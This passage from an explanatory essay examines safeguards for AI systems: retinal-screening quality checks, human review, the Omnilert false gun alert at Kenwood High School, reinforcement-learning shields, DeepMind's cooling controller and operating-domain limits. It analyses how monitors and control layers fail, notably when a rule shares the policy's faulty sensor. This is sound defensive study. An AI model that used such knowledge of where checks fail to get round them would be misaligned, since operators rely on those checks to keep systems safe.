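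Better photography reduces the need for refusals. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that only 0.2% of 1,996 images were unreadable in a programme that used one model of camera and constant lighting. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports that 26.7% of 3,164 images were unreadable in Liberia. The Liberian figure includes patients whose eye conditions made a good photograph impossible, so lighting and equipment don't explain the whole gap.

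Even an ideal quality check would catch only poor images. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a disease the classifier has never seen would pass.

### Sending outputs to a person

The safest form of human review covers every output. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) describes a Thai trial of Google's system in which regional specialists re-read each image as a precaution. This also catches errors the system makes with high confidence, but it saves the specialists no work.

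Most products therefore send only some outputs to a person. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in London. Under its rule, a visit goes to a human grader if the software finds signs of disease, cannot assess the image or fails to process it. An unreadable photograph cannot pass as a healthy one as long as the software recognises that it is unreadable.

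Depending on the system, between 430 and 6,140 of every 10,000 visits without visible retinopathy would have gone to a human grader. Of every 1,000 patients who needed a referral, the systems would have missed between 13 and 163, and no one would have looked at their photographs.

The systems missed between 0.5% and 4.2% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. In records from two London programmes, the first human grader had judged that 3.6% of active cases did not need a referral. This comparison slightly favours the human graders, because a second grader checked only some of the first grader's decisions and the rest were counted as correct.

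In London's screening programme, a second grader re-reads 10% of the photographs in which the first grader found no disease. Operators could check a classifier's confident answers in the same way. If the software wrongly cleared 50 patients, re-checking 10% of the cleared cases would catch about five of them. The other 45 would still get a wrong result, but the operator would learn that the error rate was too high. Brant and colleagues randomly sampled roughly 400 images each quarter from all uses of Google's system. Random sampling is one of the few practical ways to measure silent failures in deployment, because it doesn't depend on the software's own confidence.

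### The gun alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert, an American security company, sells software that scans footage from a school's existing cameras for guns. If a detection clears a threshold, the company's staff review it and can pass it to school safety officials, who decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County's schools connected more than 7,000 cameras to the system.

On October 20, 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student who was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed by four students in November 2026 alleges the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The state's inspector general for education found that a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and its reflections set off the alert, rather than the crisp packet alone.

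A joint statement by the schools and the police, which East County Times printed in *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
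| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the lawsuit, officers drew their guns, ordered the teenagers onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

Omnilert's staff passed on a false alert, but the local reviewers corrected it within two minutes. The failure was therefore not silent, but it still did harm. The principal received alerts and cancellations for information only, and the lawsuit alleges that she had not acknowledged the cancellation when she sent a screenshot of the original footage to the school's officer. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged an image or watched a video on a phone could overlook a cancellation message.

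The schools had a procedure and their reviewers followed it, but nothing stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police by another route. The students therefore go too far when they allege in their complaint that the schools used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

In response, the schools added reminders to their annual safety training and told principals to call the safety director with any concerns. Training may help, but only if a frightened principal remembers it. Software could mark every copy of a cancelled image as cancelled, and police dispatchers could check an alert's status with the school safety office before sending officers. The inspector general recommended changes to the notifications as well as more training.

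The case doesn't justify removing the reviewers. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four police calls. The other flags were not all mistakes, since some were for replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, but sending armed officers to every one would have been dangerous. The district budgeted $560,000 a year for the monitoring, or about $5 per student.

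Reviewers who see only alerts cannot find a gun that the software has missed. Another lawsuit, over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has ruled on this claim. If it is true, more careful review of alerts would not have helped. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more guns but would also give reviewers more false alerts.

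### Overriding an action

People cannot review the actions of an agent that acts many times a second. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues add that the agent would need something safe to do while it waited for an answer. Engineers instead write rules that automatically replace dangerous actions. In the paper's example, a robot helicopter that gets too close to the ground ignores its learned policy and spins its propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues consider this approach adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could write a rule for every possible disaster in running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

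Suppose the helicopter's rule is to climb whenever it is below 5 metres. If it is descending at 6 metres per second and can slow by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop, so the rule acts too late. The rule also makes landing impossible, so engineers have to add an exception, which the helicopter may apply at the wrong time.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) proposed a more systematic method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a model of what could follow and blocks or replaces it if the result might be unsafe. Engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of how the world can respond to each action. Before the agent starts, a computer works out which states are safe:

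1. Start with the set of all states that do not break the rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

W is the set of states that remain. The shield allows an action only if every state that could follow is in W. At a height of 4 metres and a descent of 6 metres per second, the helicopter has not crashed yet, but nothing it does can prevent a crash. The procedure therefore excludes that combination of height and speed from W, which a rule about height alone cannot do.

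The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces unsafe choices during training and the agent receives no penalty for them, the agent may never learn to avoid them, which would make it dangerous to remove the shield after training.

This method guarantees safety if the model includes everything that can happen and the shield receives the true state. Both conditions can fail in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose the helicopter descends 3 metres in the half second between the shield's checks. The shield allows the descent to continue only if the helicopter will still be at least 6 metres up at the next check, so the measured height must be at least 9 metres.

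| True height | Measured height | Distance really needed to stop | Shield's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 12 m | 6 m | Allow | 9 m left, enough to stop |
| 8 m | 8 m | 6 m | Brake | Stops at 2 m |
| 8 m | 20 m | 6 m | Allow | 5 m left, too late to stop |
| 10 m | 10 m | 9 m, because of a heavy load | Allow | 7 m left, too late to stop |

In the third row, the shield has a correct model but the wrong height. The simpler rule has the same weakness. A rule that triggers a climb below 5 metres won't act while the altitude reads 20 metres, however close the ground is.

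Such an error is worse than a broken safety rule alone because the learned policy probably uses the same altitude reading. The policy may continue the descent because the reading indicates plenty of room, so the same error both creates the danger and disables the protection. The power-grid agent would have the same problem if its overload rule relied on the same misread supply.

In the fourth row the height is right but the shield's model is wrong, because it doesn't account for the heavy load. Engineers can allow for a range of loads by assuming the longest stopping distance, but the helicopter would then start braking at 12 metres even when it was empty and could safely brake later.

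### DeepMind's cooling controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google combined several restrictions in a controller for the cooling systems of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible settings. The controller then picks the settings that should use the least energy within its safety limits.

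It has eight safeguards:

- The controller discards actions if it has low confidence that they are good.
- It checks the chosen action against limits written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checks it again against its own limits.
- Software continuously monitors whether the controller is breaking a safety limit.
- If it does, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
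- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.
- The controller, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant contact with the equipment in the building.
- Conventional rules can take over the cooling when the AI is not in control.
- Human operators can override the AI at any time.

The confidence check is probably the least reliable of these on unfamiliar inputs, since a network can be confident and wrong. The written limits still apply in that case, so either layer of checks can reject a forbidden setting. The local check also protects against a faulty instruction from the cloud. But a thermometer that reads too low could mislead the controller and both checks unless the local system has another source for the temperature. Gamble and Gao do not describe one.

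The engineers also confined the controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. It still improved efficiency by around 30% on average, up from 12% at its launch nine months earlier. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

These figures are good evidence that a system can remain very useful under strict limits, but weak evidence that the limits prevented accidents, because the article does not report how often any safeguard was triggered or what would have happened without it. Cooling is also easier to safeguard than flying or driving. The data centres already had conventional controls that could take over, and making a decision every five minutes leaves more time for checks than flying a helicopter does.

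### Limiting where a system is used

Engineers can also restrict a system to conditions they have tested. Makers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain, which may specify certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A robotaxi should not take a trip that would leave this domain. The freeway bans on Waymo worked this way.

A limit on where a self-driving car may operate can prevent failures that nobody understands. It is also fairly independent of the car's perception if it uses a map and satellite positioning. Weather limits are harder to enforce. If the car judges fog from its own cameras, the limit depends on the same perception whose failures it is meant to guard against. A weather station could supply the information separately.

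Amodei and colleagues describe a similar limit for agents that are still learning. A quadcopter can try unfamiliar manoeuvres high above the ground, because a person or another program has time to rescue it if something goes wrong. To set this limit, engineers need to know how long a rescue takes, but they don't have to predict which manoeuvre will fail.

A limit on use can also exclude people who need the system. A clinic in southern India could reduce refusals by screening only patients aged 60 or under. In the sample that Brant and colleagues studied, this would have cut the refusal rate from 20.9% to 14.9%. But it would have excluded 1,535 people, about a third of the sample, including 1,036 whose photographs the software had accepted.

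Buyers can respect such limits only if they know about them. The plaintiffs in the Antioch lawsuit argue that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon affect its software. A school with that information could move a camera or keep a guard at a door the camera covers badly. According to Matthews, the Maryland students want a stricter limit and have asked a court to stop the schools and police from using Omnilert until they adopt adequate verification procedures and training. Such a pause would prevent false alerts from the software, but also any real warnings.

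### The argument over such limits

The main argument for hand-written limits is that they are easy to add and check. An engineer can write a rule such as "never descend below 5 metres over the car park" in an afternoon, and a regulator can read and test it. Like removing a label, such a rule also works against confident errors, provided that it isn't triggered by the network's confidence. Formal shields take more work because someone has to build a model of the world, but engineers can inspect that model too.

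Engineers writing a rule about results need to anticipate the harm, but not every way it could happen. The objection from critics that somebody has to foresee the failure is therefore more serious for rules about causes. Engineers who train a cleaning robot in a factory might not think to write "do not wash pets", but a rule against using chemicals on anything that moves would still protect pets. A minimum height keeps a helicopter from hitting the ground, whether it is descending because of a gust of wind, a bad policy or a weak battery, as long as the altitude reading is correct and the helicopter can still climb.

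Rules can also cause harm, as Uber's one-second braking delay did in Tempe. The more rules a system has, the more likely two of them are to conflict in a situation nobody tested.

The usefulness lost to a limit is often easy to measure, as with the refused photographs and the smaller energy savings, but the benefit is harder because prevented accidents leave no record. Companies may therefore relax a limit that seems to achieve nothing. They would have better evidence for that decision if they ran the system in simulation without the limit, or recorded what it would have done each time a rule intervened.

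The objection about shared perception is the strongest, because it applies even when engineers have foreseen the danger and written the right rule. Engineers usually respond by giving the rule its own sensor. Suppose a camera-based estimate of altitude is dangerously high on one descent in 1,000, and so is a separate radar altimeter. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong together on about one descent in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both are wrong on about one in 10,000. That is ten times better than one sensor, but a hundred times worse than if the errors were unrelated. Two cameras of the same model, or two networks trained on the same photographs, are likely to share more of their errors than a camera and a radar.

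The second sensor helps only if the system acts on its warning. The helicopter could climb whenever either sensor read below 5 metres. This would protect it if one sensor wrongly read 20 metres, but would also make it climb whenever either one wrongly read below 5. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, was an independent safeguard of this kind.

A safe default covers cases in which the readings disagree or stop arriving. If one sensor gives 4 metres and the other 20, the helicopter can stop descending without determining which is right. The data-centre controller could hand over to conventional rules, and a photo app can show no label. Finding a default is harder when every option carries a risk. Climbing is dangerous under a bridge, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road when it tried to pull over. In the Thai clinics, the software's seemingly cautious default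 of referring every patient with an unreadable photograph was safe only for patients who could get to the other clinic.
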